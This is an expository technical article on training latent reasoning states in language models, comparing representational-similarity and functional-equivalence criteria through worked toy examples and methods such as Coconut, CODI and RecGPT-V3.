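# Representational similarity and functional equivalence as criteria for training latent reasoning states

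## Latent reasoning states and two ways to judge them

A latent reasoning state is a vector of numbers that a language model computes and uses in place of a reasoning step it would otherwise have written out. Researchers have built such states into language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, mainly to make reasoning shorter and faster. People can't check a vector by reading it, as they can a written step, so those who train these models need another way to tell whether it is an adequate replacement. A latent state meets the representational criterion if it is close to a chosen target, such as the vector the model computed when it did write the step. It meets the functional criterion if the rest of the model behaves as it did when the written step was there. Training methods often combine the two criteria, but a state can meet one without meeting the other.

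### How a transformer reasons in text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer's output at each position is the hidden state at that position. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for each vocabulary entry, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as softmax(W hₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state at position t.

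Positions exchange information through attention. At every layer, each position produces two vectors, a key and a value. A later position compares its own query vector with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to take in. Since the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a standard transformer's memory of the context, consisting of a pair of matrices at each layer that lengthen with every new position. A later token can get information from an earlier position only through this cache.

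Suppose Mia buys 4 notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model that answers at once has to reach "8" within a fixed number of layers. A model that uses a chain of thought first writes "4 × 3 = 12", then "20 − 12 = 8", and then answers. Each written token goes back into the model as input, so the subtraction can start from a finished multiplication. Hao and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, say written reasoning helps because looping outputs back to the input increases the network's effective depth. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that a lot of a model's capability comes from verbalized reasoning. He also describes monitoring that text as the company's main bet for checking how well its alignment methods work, which is one reason to care about what happens when models reason without it.

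### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Written reasoning is slow because the model generates one token at a time, and each takes a full pass through the network. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most tokens in a reasoning trace serve the text's coherence rather than its substance. In Mia's case, a sentence such as "the notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars in total" takes about a dozen tokens, but the next step needs only the result, 12.

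Words also carry much less information than hidden states can. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, whereas a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 40,960, about 2,700 times as much. These figures don't measure how much of that capacity a trained model uses, but the gap is why researchers hope that one vector could stand in for a long passage or hold several candidate next steps at once.

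Coconut, a method introduced by Hao and colleagues, lets a model carry out intermediate reasoning steps without putting them into words. A special token after the question switches the model into a latent mode, in which it uses the last hidden state at one position directly as the input at the next, instead of choosing a token and using its embedding. After a set number of these steps, another special token ends the latent mode and the model writes text as usual. Each hidden state still goes back through the whole stack, so the model keeps the extra depth. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes this family of designs with the rule that the next input is g(hₜ), where g either leaves the hidden state unchanged, as in Coconut, or applies a learned transformation to it. In Mia's problem, one or more such vectors replace "4 × 3 = 12", and the model then writes "20 − 12 = 8".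 The reader is the part of the computation that takes in these vectors and produces the later text. In Coconut, it is the same network that produced the vectors, running at later positions.

Besides hidden states, latent reasoning states can be made from weighted averages of ordinary token embeddings, or from special vectors added to the model in training for this purpose (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Beyond Language*).

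RecGPT-V3, which recommends products on the home page of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, belongs to this last group. According to the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), its developers first trained a model to reason in writing about a shopper before naming likely purchases, which took about 2,700 tokens per case. They then cut each trace into segments of up to 20 steps and replaced each segment with one latent token, up to a maximum of ten, a reduction of roughly 200 to 1. On 1,000 test cases and identical hardware, processing time fell from 1,020 seconds to 295, a 3.46-fold speedup. Quality barely changed, as measured by how often the model's top 30 predictions hit the product categories that shoppers went on to click. The hit rate was 0.3462 with latent tokens, 0.3508 with written reasoning and 0.3050 with no reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the latent version to 0.3693,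 but the written version in the comparison did not receive this extra training.

Unlike Coconut's latent states, the latent tokens of RecGPT-V3 are new vocabulary entries with learned embeddings. The vectors that enter the model are therefore the same for every shopper, and the model can process them in parallel instead of generating them one after another. Anything specific to a shopper has to arise within the model's layers, as the latent positions attend to that shopper's profile and recent clicks. The developers also trained the model to turn the latent tokens back into a readable rationale. This is weaker evidence about the tokens' content than it may seem, because even when the model has to reconstruct the whole trace, its input also includes the shopper's data and the final recommendations, and a plausible rationale could come largely from those.

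### Two criteria and their measures

Suppose a single latent state z replaces the written step "4 × 3 = 12". Training often involves two runs, a teacher that receives the written step and a student that receives z instead. Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's outputs or internal vectors. The same network can serve as both teacher and student.

An obvious target for z is h*, the teacher's hidden state at the end of the written step, just after the "12". The representational criterion requires z to be close to h*, and there are two common measures of closeness. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores their lengths. The two measures can rank candidates differently. If the target is (3, 4), then (6, 8) has a cosine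 similarity of 1 and a squared error of 25, while (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a squared error of 2. The target can also be a stretch of the key-value cache, a set of image features or the text of the missing step.

The functional criterion requires that, given z instead of the written step, the reader continue as it did after that step, with "20 − 12 = 8". It places no restriction on z itself, so a vector far from h* can meet it if the vector carries the 12 in a form the reader can use. Coconut's training uses this kind of criterion. Its loss covers only the text that remains after the latent states, and Hao and colleagues stress that the loss does not encourage a latent state to compress the words it replaced.

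To compare what models go on to write, we need measures that use the probabilities they give to possible next tokens. When there is a single correct token, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. It is the average, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for each possible token, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For example, suppose the correct answer is "8", and just before answering, the teacher gives probability 0.9 to "8" and 0.1 to "12", while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both would most likely answer 8, but the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and the cross-entropy is 0.51 for the student and 0.11 for the teacher.

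### Where to compare and what to measure

It is tempting to equate the representational criterion with distances between vectors and the functional criterion with differences between probabilities. Doing so conflates the site of a comparison with its measure. All four combinations are possible:

| Site | Distance between vectors | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| At the latent state | Squared error between z and h* | Decode z into tokens and score them against the written step |
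| Downstream | Distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states just before the answer | KL divergence between their distributions over the text that follows |

Chen and colleagues describe several methods that train an auxiliary decoder to reproduce each reasoning step from its latent vector. A low loss shows that this decoder can recover the "12" from z. A different computation produces the answer, and it may not use the 12 at all. Decoding at the latent state is therefore not a functional test, though it is easy to mistake for one because its score is a cross-entropy on text.

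By contrast, measuring the distance between hidden states just before the answer compares features that the reader has computed after taking in z. CODI, a distillation method, uses this kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues class it as indirect supervision because it sets no target for the latent states themselves, and they reserve "direct supervision" for methods that do. Their division depends on where the comparison is made, so a description such as "feature alignment" is ambiguous unless it specifies the location.

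### Three strengths of functional equivalence

"Behaves the same" can also be a stricter or looser standard. The weakest version requires only the same final answer, such as 8 with either the written step or the latent state. Benchmark results usually don't establish even this, because they show only that two systems are right equally often. For instance, RecGPT-V3 has nearly identical hit rates with written and latent reasoning, but the two versions could be succeeding on different shoppers.

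A stronger version requires the same distribution over all the text that follows. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, write this as P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, z), where x is the question, u is the written reasoning, z is what replaces it and v is any continuation. If z doesn't preserve the 12, the reader might start over and write "4 × 3 = 12, so 20 − 12 = 8". The answer is still correct, but the equation doesn't hold, because the teacher would have continued from the original step directly with the subtraction.

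To measure the failure, Seddik and Fard averaged the KL divergence over the last tokens of an output, with both runs conditioned on the same preceding words. They then compared the result with the divergence from deleting the reasoning. The score is 1 for the original text and 0 for a latent state that is no better than deleting the reasoning. They audited six methods with this score and three related measures. The three methods that require no training failed on every measure, across five open-weight models and 23 reasoning tasks. The three trained methods, tested on grade-school arithmetic problems, generally replaced the text better, and the measures distinguished between methods with similar accuracy.

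The strongest version requires the student to respond to changes as the teacher does. If Mia buys 5 notebooks, the teacher's intermediate result becomes 15 and its answer 5, and the student's answer should change to match. The same should hold for changes to the reasoning itself. We can keep the question at 4 notebooks but replace the "12" in the teacher's text with "15". If the teacher then writes "20 − 15 = 5", an equivalent student should also answer 5 when given the 4-notebook question with the latent state from the 5-notebook problem. Agreement on unaltered problems cannot establish this, since the student may bypass the latent state and work out the answer from the question. However, the standard depends on how the teacher behaves. Hao and colleagues note that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write. If the teacher still answers 8 after the edit, a student that copies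 it faithfully would disregard the latent state too.

Testing for the strongest version requires intervening on the latent state while the model runs. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) places such tests in a tradition of causal analysis that treats hidden activations as mediators between input and output. Experimenters alter these activations to find out whether they are necessary or sufficient for a result. Three interventions are common. Zeroing sets every entry of the latent state to 0. Adding noise perturbs the entries at random, by an amount the experimenter sets. Swapping replaces the latent state with one from another problem, which is normal for the model but has the wrong content.

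Zeroing z and replacing it with a state from another problem can give different results. If zeroing z ruins the answer to Mia's problem, but a state from an unrelated problem about train times leaves the 8 intact, the reader depends on having some state at that position but not on the 12. This pattern is called interface dependence without content dependence. If the state from the 5-notebook problem turns the 8 into a 5, the output depends on the state's content. RecGPT-V3's latent tokens enter the model as the same vectors for every shopper, so swapping those inputs would change nothing. An experimenter would have to swap the keys and values stored at the latent positions instead.

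## When resemblance guarantees the same behaviour and when it does not

If a latent state exactly equals its target, a fixed reader must produce the same output as long as its other inputs are unchanged. If the state only resembles its target, the output may differ, depending on which parts of the vector the reader uses.

### A toy reader

Suppose latent states have three coordinates, and the reader chooses between the answers "8" and "12" to Mia's problem. The log-odds of "8" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "12", and in this reader they equal 4 times the second coordinate. The target is (10, 1, 0), so the log-odds are 4 and "8" has a probability of 0.98. The table compares the target with three other latent states.

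| Latent state | Cosine similarity to target | Squared error | Probability of "8" | KL divergence from the target's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0), the target | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 | 4 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 0.01 | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 81.81 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The vector (10, −1, 0) has the smallest squared error of the three and a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet it reverses the answer. It is close to the target because its large first coordinate matches, but the reader doesn't use that coordinate. The vector (0, 1, 10) is almost perpendicular to the target but leaves the output unchanged, because its second coordinate matches the target's. The vector (1, 0.1, 0) points in the same direction as the target but is a tenth as long, and the probability of "8" falls to 0.60.

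This last result would change if the reader normalised its input. Most transformers rescale a vector to a standard size before each block of computation, and a reader that used only the rescaled vector would give the same output for (1, 0.1, 0) and (10, 1, 0). Length still matters in a real transformer, because the model adds each block's output to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained small language models to match a larger model's hidden states. Halfway through the network, the mean squared magnitude of these states was about 300,000 in the larger model and 100,000 in a smaller model of the same family, so they rescaled both vectors before comparing them. This removes length from the comparison, which is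 safe only to the extent that length doesn't affect the reader's output.

### What exact and near matches guarantee

The condition that the reader's other inputs stay the same is hard to meet in a language model. Even if z equals h*, the student's reader gets one new input vector, whereas the teacher's reader had the cached keys and values of the whole written step. An exact match therefore guarantees the same behaviour only if it covers everything the reader takes from the step.

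For near matches, the guarantee depends on how steeply the reader's output can change. A reader is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the latent state changes the log-odds by at most L times the distance moved. In the toy example, L is 4 and the log-odds at the target are 4, so "8" remains the more likely answer for any latent state less than 1 away from the target. The vector (10, −1, 0) is 2 away, so the guarantee does not cover it. Even among vectors of the target's length, cosine similarity would have to exceed 0.995 to give the same guarantee, because long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small.

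*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives a bound of this kind for the last step of a transformer, softmax(W hₜ). The Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most the distance between the hidden states times a constant. That constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, divided by √2. But a latent state usually passes through many layers before it affects the answer. We can bound the whole reader by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the product may be so large that the guarantee covers only tiny errors. We also can't use the bound to tell which distant vectors are harmless, such as (0, 1, 10).

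A local approximation is more informative because it takes direction into account. Let d = z − h* be the error in the latent state. The Jacobian J records how fast each of the reader's logits, the scores that go into the softmax, changes with each coordinate of the latent state. The Fisher matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of output probabilities, measures how much changes in the logits alter the distribution. For small d,

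KL ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd.

*FishBack* (2026) derives this formula for steering, in which experimenters alter a hidden state to change a model's output. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives it for a teacher and a student. The formula has no term proportional to d because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the two vectors coincide. For the same reason, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, the network's curvature contributes nothing at that point, so JᵀFJ is the exact matrix of the KL divergence's second derivatives there.

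Squared error is dᵀd, which weights all directions equally, while the KL divergence weights them by their effect on the prediction. In the toy example, the formula reduces to about 0.14 times the squared error in the second coordinate, and errors in the other two add nothing. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* uses the weighted form as a training penalty, so a small error in an influential direction can add more to the loss than a large error elsewhere.

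The approximation is inaccurate for larger errors. For (10, −1, 0) it gives 0.57, while the true KL divergence is 3.86. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* also gives an exact expression, which accumulates the Fisher weighting along a straight path from the teacher's logits to the student's. In this case the path crosses the point where both answers are equally likely, and the weighting there is about 14 times as large as at the target. Training on the KL divergence itself, by running the reader on z, accounts for this change in weighting without calculating J.

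### When several steps are valid

So far there has been one correct target, but a problem can often be solved in more than one way. To find Mia's change, we can calculate 4 × 3 = 12 and subtract it from 20, or we can subtract 3 dollars four times, starting with 20 − 3 = 17. Suppose the target is +1 for the multiplication and −1 for the first subtraction, and both occur equally often in the training data after questions that the model can't tell apart. The mean squared error of a prediction z is then

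½(z − 1)² + ½(z + 1)² = z² + 1.

Suppose two valid steps, represented by z = 1 and z = −1, are equally common. The expected squared error for an output z is then z² + 1, which is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 1. Either valid step would give 2. Squared error therefore trains the model to produce the average of the valid steps, which may not correspond to any step. Cosine similarity has a related problem. If two equally common targets are unit vectors at right angles, the best single direction lies halfway between them.

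*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) derives the equivalence between minimising squared error and maximising the likelihood of the targets under a Gaussian with fixed variance, which helps explain the averaging. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot give two separate steps higher probability than the points between them. A model trained on the text instead predicts a distribution over tokens, so it would give half of its probability to each way of starting, and sampling a token would commit it to one of them.

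An averaged latent state could still be useful if a reader learned to treat it as a mixture of candidate steps, but a squared-error loss on the latent state doesn't train the reader to do so.

### How a reader can ignore a well-matched state

Now suppose there is only one valid step, the latent state matches its target perfectly and the model answers correctly. The reader may still make no use of the latent state. To see why, consider a training objective that adds a loss on the answer to a loss on the latent state:

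−log p(y | x, z) + λD(z, h*).

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, D measures the distance from the target and λ weights that distance. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this objective to describe earlier systems that reason with visual latent states. In some of those systems, the second term measures how well the latent states reconstruct a written derivation.

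The term D(z, h*) depends only on the latent state and its target, so it is zero whenever they are equal, whatever the reader does. The answer term depends only on the probability of y. Since the model computes z from x, z can't contain any information about y that is absent from x. A sufficiently powerful reader can therefore achieve the lowest possible answer loss from x alone and give the same output for every z. If this reader is combined with a latent state that matches its target exactly, both terms are at their minimum and the latent state has no effect on the answer.

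Wei and colleagues define a family of such readers, which give the same answer distribution for a given question whichever latent state they receive, provided the model can produce that state. They found two systems that behave almost exactly like this. RoT, which uses continuous latent states, had an accuracy of 0.43 normally and 0.42 when they swapped in states from other problems, but only 0.01 when they deleted or randomised the states. Its reader therefore needed states like those the model produces, but did not depend on their problem-specific content. DLR-SFT, which uses discrete codes as its latent states, had an accuracy of 0.53, and deleting the codes only reduced it to 0.51, so the reader bypassed them almost completely. CALR, their own method, removes the direct route from question to answer by training the latent states through a reader that doesn't see the question.

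Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, make the same argument about vision-language models trained in two stages. The first stage aligns latent states with the embeddings of helper images while also training on text, and the second trains on text alone. They add that a bypass is stable once it forms, because when the reader's output no longer depends on z, the text loss has almost no gradient with respect to z and training does little to improve the content of z. Their method, AnchorSim, penalises the model when its predictions with and without the latent states agree.

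Luo and colleagues describe a complete bypass as zero conditional mutual information, I(y; z | x) = 0, where x includes the image and any preceding text. This quantity measures how much z reduces uncertainty about the output y once x is known. It is zero if the reader ignores z, but it is also zero if the model computes z deterministically from x, however heavily the reader relies on z. Each x then has only one z, so z adds no information. The measure can reveal dependence only if z varies while x stays the same, for instance when an experimenter swaps in states from other problems. Wei and colleagues' definition avoids this limitation because it compares the reader's outputs across different latent states for the same question.

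The bypass argument shows that training could end in a bypass without raising the loss, but not that it must. A real reader has a limited number of layers, and if it can't complete both the multiplication and the subtraction within them, using a latent state that already contains the 12 will lower its answer loss. A bypass is therefore more likely when the reader can solve the problem unaided, or when nearby text reveals the result.

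Matching the teacher's whole output distribution also does not, on its own, establish that the latent state carries the computation. A student can continue with "20 − 12 = 8" just as the teacher does, with a KL divergence of zero, by working out the 12 again in later layers. Output matching is better evidence when the written step contained something that later layers could not recover elsewhere, such as an arbitrary choice between two valid methods that affects how the text continues.

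### Does representational similarity imply functional similarity?

Almudévar and Ortega prove that it does, which seems to contradict the toy example. But their definitions concern the information in two representations across a whole dataset, whereas a training loss compares one vector with another. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if each contains all the information about Y that the other does:

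I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Two representations are representationally similar if the same equation holds with the input X in place of Y. If the input determines the correct answer, representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer. The reverse doesn't follow, since two representations can agree on everything relevant to the answer but differ in what they encode about other details of the input.

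This result does not cover a fixed reader. Almudévar and Ortega note that functional similarity in their sense means that perfect readers, which can extract all the available information, would make identical predictions. It doesn't require this of two arbitrary readers. In the toy example, suppose we reverse the sign of the second coordinate in every latent state. This loses no information, and a new reader that multiplies this coordinate by −4 would give the same outputs as before, but the original reader would reverse every prediction.

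A second version of the theorem limits what readers can do by using usable information, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a particular family of predictors, such as linear ones, can achieve with a representation. The proof keeps the original reader h₂ for Z₂ but places a map ψ in front of it that converts Z₁ into Z₂ without error, so h₂(ψ(Z₁)) = h₂(Z₂). For the reversed latent states, ψ would change the sign back. If we allow no conversion, Z₁ must already equal Z₂, and the theorem guarantees no more than the exact-match rule.

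Almudévar and Ortega also tested the relationship on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer's vectors that a fitted map could predict from the other's. For functional similarity, they trained a map from one network's layer to the other network's reader and measured how much accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy.

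Even a similarity score close to 1 does not guarantee the same behaviour from a particular reader. If the first coordinate in the toy example has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, a map that preserves only the first still explains 99% of the variance, but it loses the only coordinate that affects the answer.

The theorem is more relevant to methods that train the reader along with the latent states, because the reader can then adapt to a new encoding. The reader can also learn to ignore the latent states, as the bypass argument shows.

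### Earlier work on matching features and outputs

The choice between the two criteria predates latent reasoning. Early distillation methods trained a small model, the student, to match only the outputs of a larger teacher. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) added "hints", which required the student to predict the teacher's intermediate features as well. Because the student's layers were narrower, a learned mapping converted its features to the teacher's dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, one student had about a tenth as many parameters as its teacher and still outperformed it.

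More recent results suggest that feature matching works better when added to output matching than when it replaces it. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, compared losses for training a student of about 3.2 billion parameters from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. With a loss on intermediate features alone, the student scored about 4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 28% on MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. With a KL loss on the outputs, it scored 65.9% on GSM8K and 59.9% on MMLU, and adding the feature loss raised these scores to 67.5% and 60.6%. Feature matching alone may have failed partly because a loss at an intermediate layer gives the layers above it no training signal.

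The benefit of adding feature matching also varies. Guigon and colleagues trained students from scratch and found no consistent gain over output distillation on downstream tests, although matching hidden states before distilling outputs slightly improved next-token prediction. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports gains of 2–3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for students assembled from the teacher's layers. These students start with the teacher's way of encoding information, which may make its features more useful to them.

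Model stitching allows a more direct comparison because the layers that read the features stay frozen. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues used a linear map to join the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. They fitted the map either by direct matching, which minimises the squared error between features, or by task loss matching, which minimises the error in the final output. With ResNet-20, task loss matching preserved nearly all the accuracy, whereas direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at others. When they trained the best direct match further on the task loss, the features moved away from their targets as performance improved.

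High accuracy in a stitched network can be misleading, however. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether each layer of a network scored as more similar to itself than to the network's other layers. Direct matching passed every time, while task loss matching passed in 64% of cases for one type of image classifier and 24% for a small vision transformer. They argue that task loss matching tends to produce vectors that lead the upper layers to the right answer but are unlike those the layers normally receive. Training a latent state only on a frozen reader's outputs could have the same effect.

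Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. They approximate a model's hidden state using a small number of active features, which researchers then try to interpret. They are usually trained to minimise the squared error of the approximation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead put the approximation back into the model and minimised the KL divergence from its original output. At one layer of GPT-2 small, this used an average of 27.5 active features, compared with 69.4 under the usual loss, while worsening the model's predictions by about the same amount. But the hidden states at later layers differed more from the originals, so the model may have reached similar outputs through a different computation. Adding a squared-error loss at those layers largely removed this difference and raised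 the average number of active features only to 36.8. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also found that combining KL divergence with squared error worked better than KL divergence alone.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces next-latent prediction, which combines the two criteria in training a language model. A small additional network predicts the model's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. One loss measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. Another measures the KL divergence between the token distributions that a frozen copy of the output layer produces from each. Because the small network is given the next token, it doesn't have to average over possible continuations. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both the next token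 and the next hidden state perfectly, each hidden state contains everything in the preceding text that helps to predict the rest. But the model doesn't have to rely on the hidden state for this information, because it can still attend to the earlier text directly.

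## How Coconut and CODI train latent states

Coconut and CODI both feed the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. Coconut's training loss covers only the text after the latent states, while CODI's also compares the student's activations with those of a teacher that has read the written reasoning.

### Coconut's stages

Hao and colleagues begin with ordinary training on written reasoning, then replace the written steps with latent states in stages, starting with the first step. For GSM8K they used two latent states per step. In Mia's problem, the initial training text is the question followed by "4 × 3 = 12", "20 − 12 = 8" and the answer, 8. In stage 1, two latent states, z₁ and z₂, replace "4 × 3 = 12". In stage 2, four latent states replace both equations, and the model writes only the answer. Stage 3 has six latent states, and a last stage keeps those six but deletes any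 written steps that remain in longer solutions. The model trained for 6 epochs (passes through the training data) on full written reasoning and 3 on each later stage, then stayed in the last stage until epoch 50.

The stage 1 loss for Mia's problem is

−log P("20 − 12 = 8", then "8" | question, z₁, z₂),

which is the sum of the cross-entropies of the remaining tokens. Training therefore changes a latent state only through its effect on these tokens. To write the second equation, the model has to produce "12". If it gives that token a low probability, the gradient passes back through attention to the keys and values stored at the latent positions, and from there into the layers that computed z₁ and z₂. Encoding the 12 in these states would lower the loss. Learning to multiply 4 by 3 afresh while writing the equation would lower it just as well.

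This is a functional criterion, but it weakens during training. In stage 1 the model has to continue as the original solution did, with the right subtraction, but by the last stage it only has to give the right answer. The loss also compares the model's output with the text in the dataset rather than with a teacher's probabilities, so it penalises valid continuations that differ from that text.

Because the latent states have no target, they need not represent any single written step. Hao and colleagues examined this using ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. In one puzzle, when they switched the model back to text after one latent state, the most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two latent states, the most likely category, with a probability of 0.87, was "rorpus", which lies on a path through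 a different first category, "grimpus". The first latent state had evidently represented more than one option. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on such puzzles. Since Coconut trains the reader together with the latent states, the reader can learn to use states that represent several options.

### How much the latent states contribute

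Hao and colleagues trained several variants of GPT-2 to separate the effect of the latent states from that of the staged training. ProntoQA is a simpler set of logic puzzles.

| Variant | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, identical "pause" tokens instead of latent states | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
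| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Latent states, last stage only | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the training stages account for almost all of the improvement over answering directly. A model trained in the same stages, but with nothing in place of the removed steps, did about as well as Coconut. On arithmetic, however, Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with pause tokens, which also has extra positions to compute in but can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Feeding the hidden state back therefore helps with arithmetic, but this result doesn't show how much the reader depends on what a particular state contains. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), perturbing Coconut's latent states had little effect on its output.

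The variant trained only on the last stage had the same architecture and final loss as Coconut, but on GSM8K it did no better than a model with no reasoning. The answer alone seems to be too weak a training signal for GPT-2 to learn useful latent states. Coconut has a stronger signal because its early stages also train on the remaining written steps.

### CODI's three losses

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) get the stronger signal from a teacher instead. They suspected that Coconut's stages cause forgetting and that a mistake learned in one stage carries over to the next, so CODI trains in a single phase. The same network serves as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the question and the correct written steps, followed by "The answer is:" and the answer. The student reads the question, generates six latent states between two special tokens, and then continues with the same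 prompt and answer. A small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it is fed back as input.

The total loss is

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD.

L_teacher is the cross-entropy on the written steps and the answer, and it keeps the network able to reason in text. L_student is the cross-entropy on the answer alone, given the question and the latent states. L_KD, the distillation term, compares the two runs at one token, the colon in "The answer is:":

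L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |sg[hₗ(teacher)] − hₗ(student)|.

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, M is the number of layers, and the bars are the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The abbreviation sg means "stop gradient". The optimiser treats the teacher's state as a constant when it computes this term's gradient, so the term pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. Since the two share weights, each update still changes the teacher's state somewhat.

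Some layers have much larger activations than others, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's difference by the standard deviation of the teacher's activations in the batch. Their code uses a smoothed L1 loss, which is quadratic for small differences. They set all three weights to 1 for GPT-2 but raised γ, the weight on the distillation term, to 20 for LLaMA-3.2-1B because that term was much smaller for that model.

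### The shift derivation and the missing softmax

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for comparing the runs at the colon. They cite evidence that the token just before an answer encodes a lot of information about it, and they present a derivation in which written reasoning adds a shift to the colon's hidden state that a student can learn to reproduce.

Let Q be the question, R the written reasoning, P the answer prompt and q the colon's query vector. The attention output at the colon is

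a = W_V[Q; R; P] softmax(W_K[Q; R; P]ᵀq / √d),

where W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce keys and values, and √d is a scaling factor. Shen and colleagues drop the softmax and the scaling factor. What remains is a plain sum over positions, from which the contribution of R separates neatly:

a ≈ a₀ + W_V R(W_K R)ᵀq,

where a₀ is the output without the written reasoning. They then pass the extra term through a nonlinear function f, which stands for the rest of the layer, and conclude that the hidden state equals the one without reasoning plus a shift.

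The softmax matters because it makes the attention weights add up to 1. Any attention that the colon pays to R comes at the expense of Q and P. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived the exact form for a method that inserts trained vectors into a model's attention, and the same algebra applies here:

a = (1 − λ)a₀ + λa_R.

In this formula, a_R is the output from attending to R alone and λ is the share of attention that R receives. Suppose that in one coordinate a₀ is 8, a_R is 4 and λ is 0.75. The output is then 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. The approximation adds R's contribution of 3 to the original 8 and gives 11, an increase instead of a decrease.

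The derivation has two other gaps. First, a nonlinear f applied to a sum does not generally equal the sum of f applied to each term. Second, above the first layer, the answer prompt's tokens have already attended to the written reasoning, so the keys, values and query that the derivation holds fixed differ between the two runs.

The loss is still valid, because any two vectors differ by some shift and the optimiser can reduce the distance between them whatever its origin. The exact formula is also rather encouraging for latent reasoning. All else equal, latent states can reproduce the effect of written steps on an attention head if they draw the same share of attention and supply the same weighted average of values, even if no individual latent state resembles a written token. But the support for matching at the colon is empirical and comes from the ablations, not the derivation.

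### Matching features after the latent states

CODI is a mixed case because it matches feature vectors, but only after the latent states, at the colon before the answer. The latent states can take any form that produces the right activations there.

The model predicts the first answer token only from the last-layer hidden state at the colon, so the latent states can affect that token only through this state. If the student's state there equals the teacher's, the two runs must give the first answer token the same probabilities. A near match also gives a better guarantee at the colon than at the latent states, because only the output matrix and the softmax remain to be applied, and the bound on the Fisher–Rao distance applies directly.

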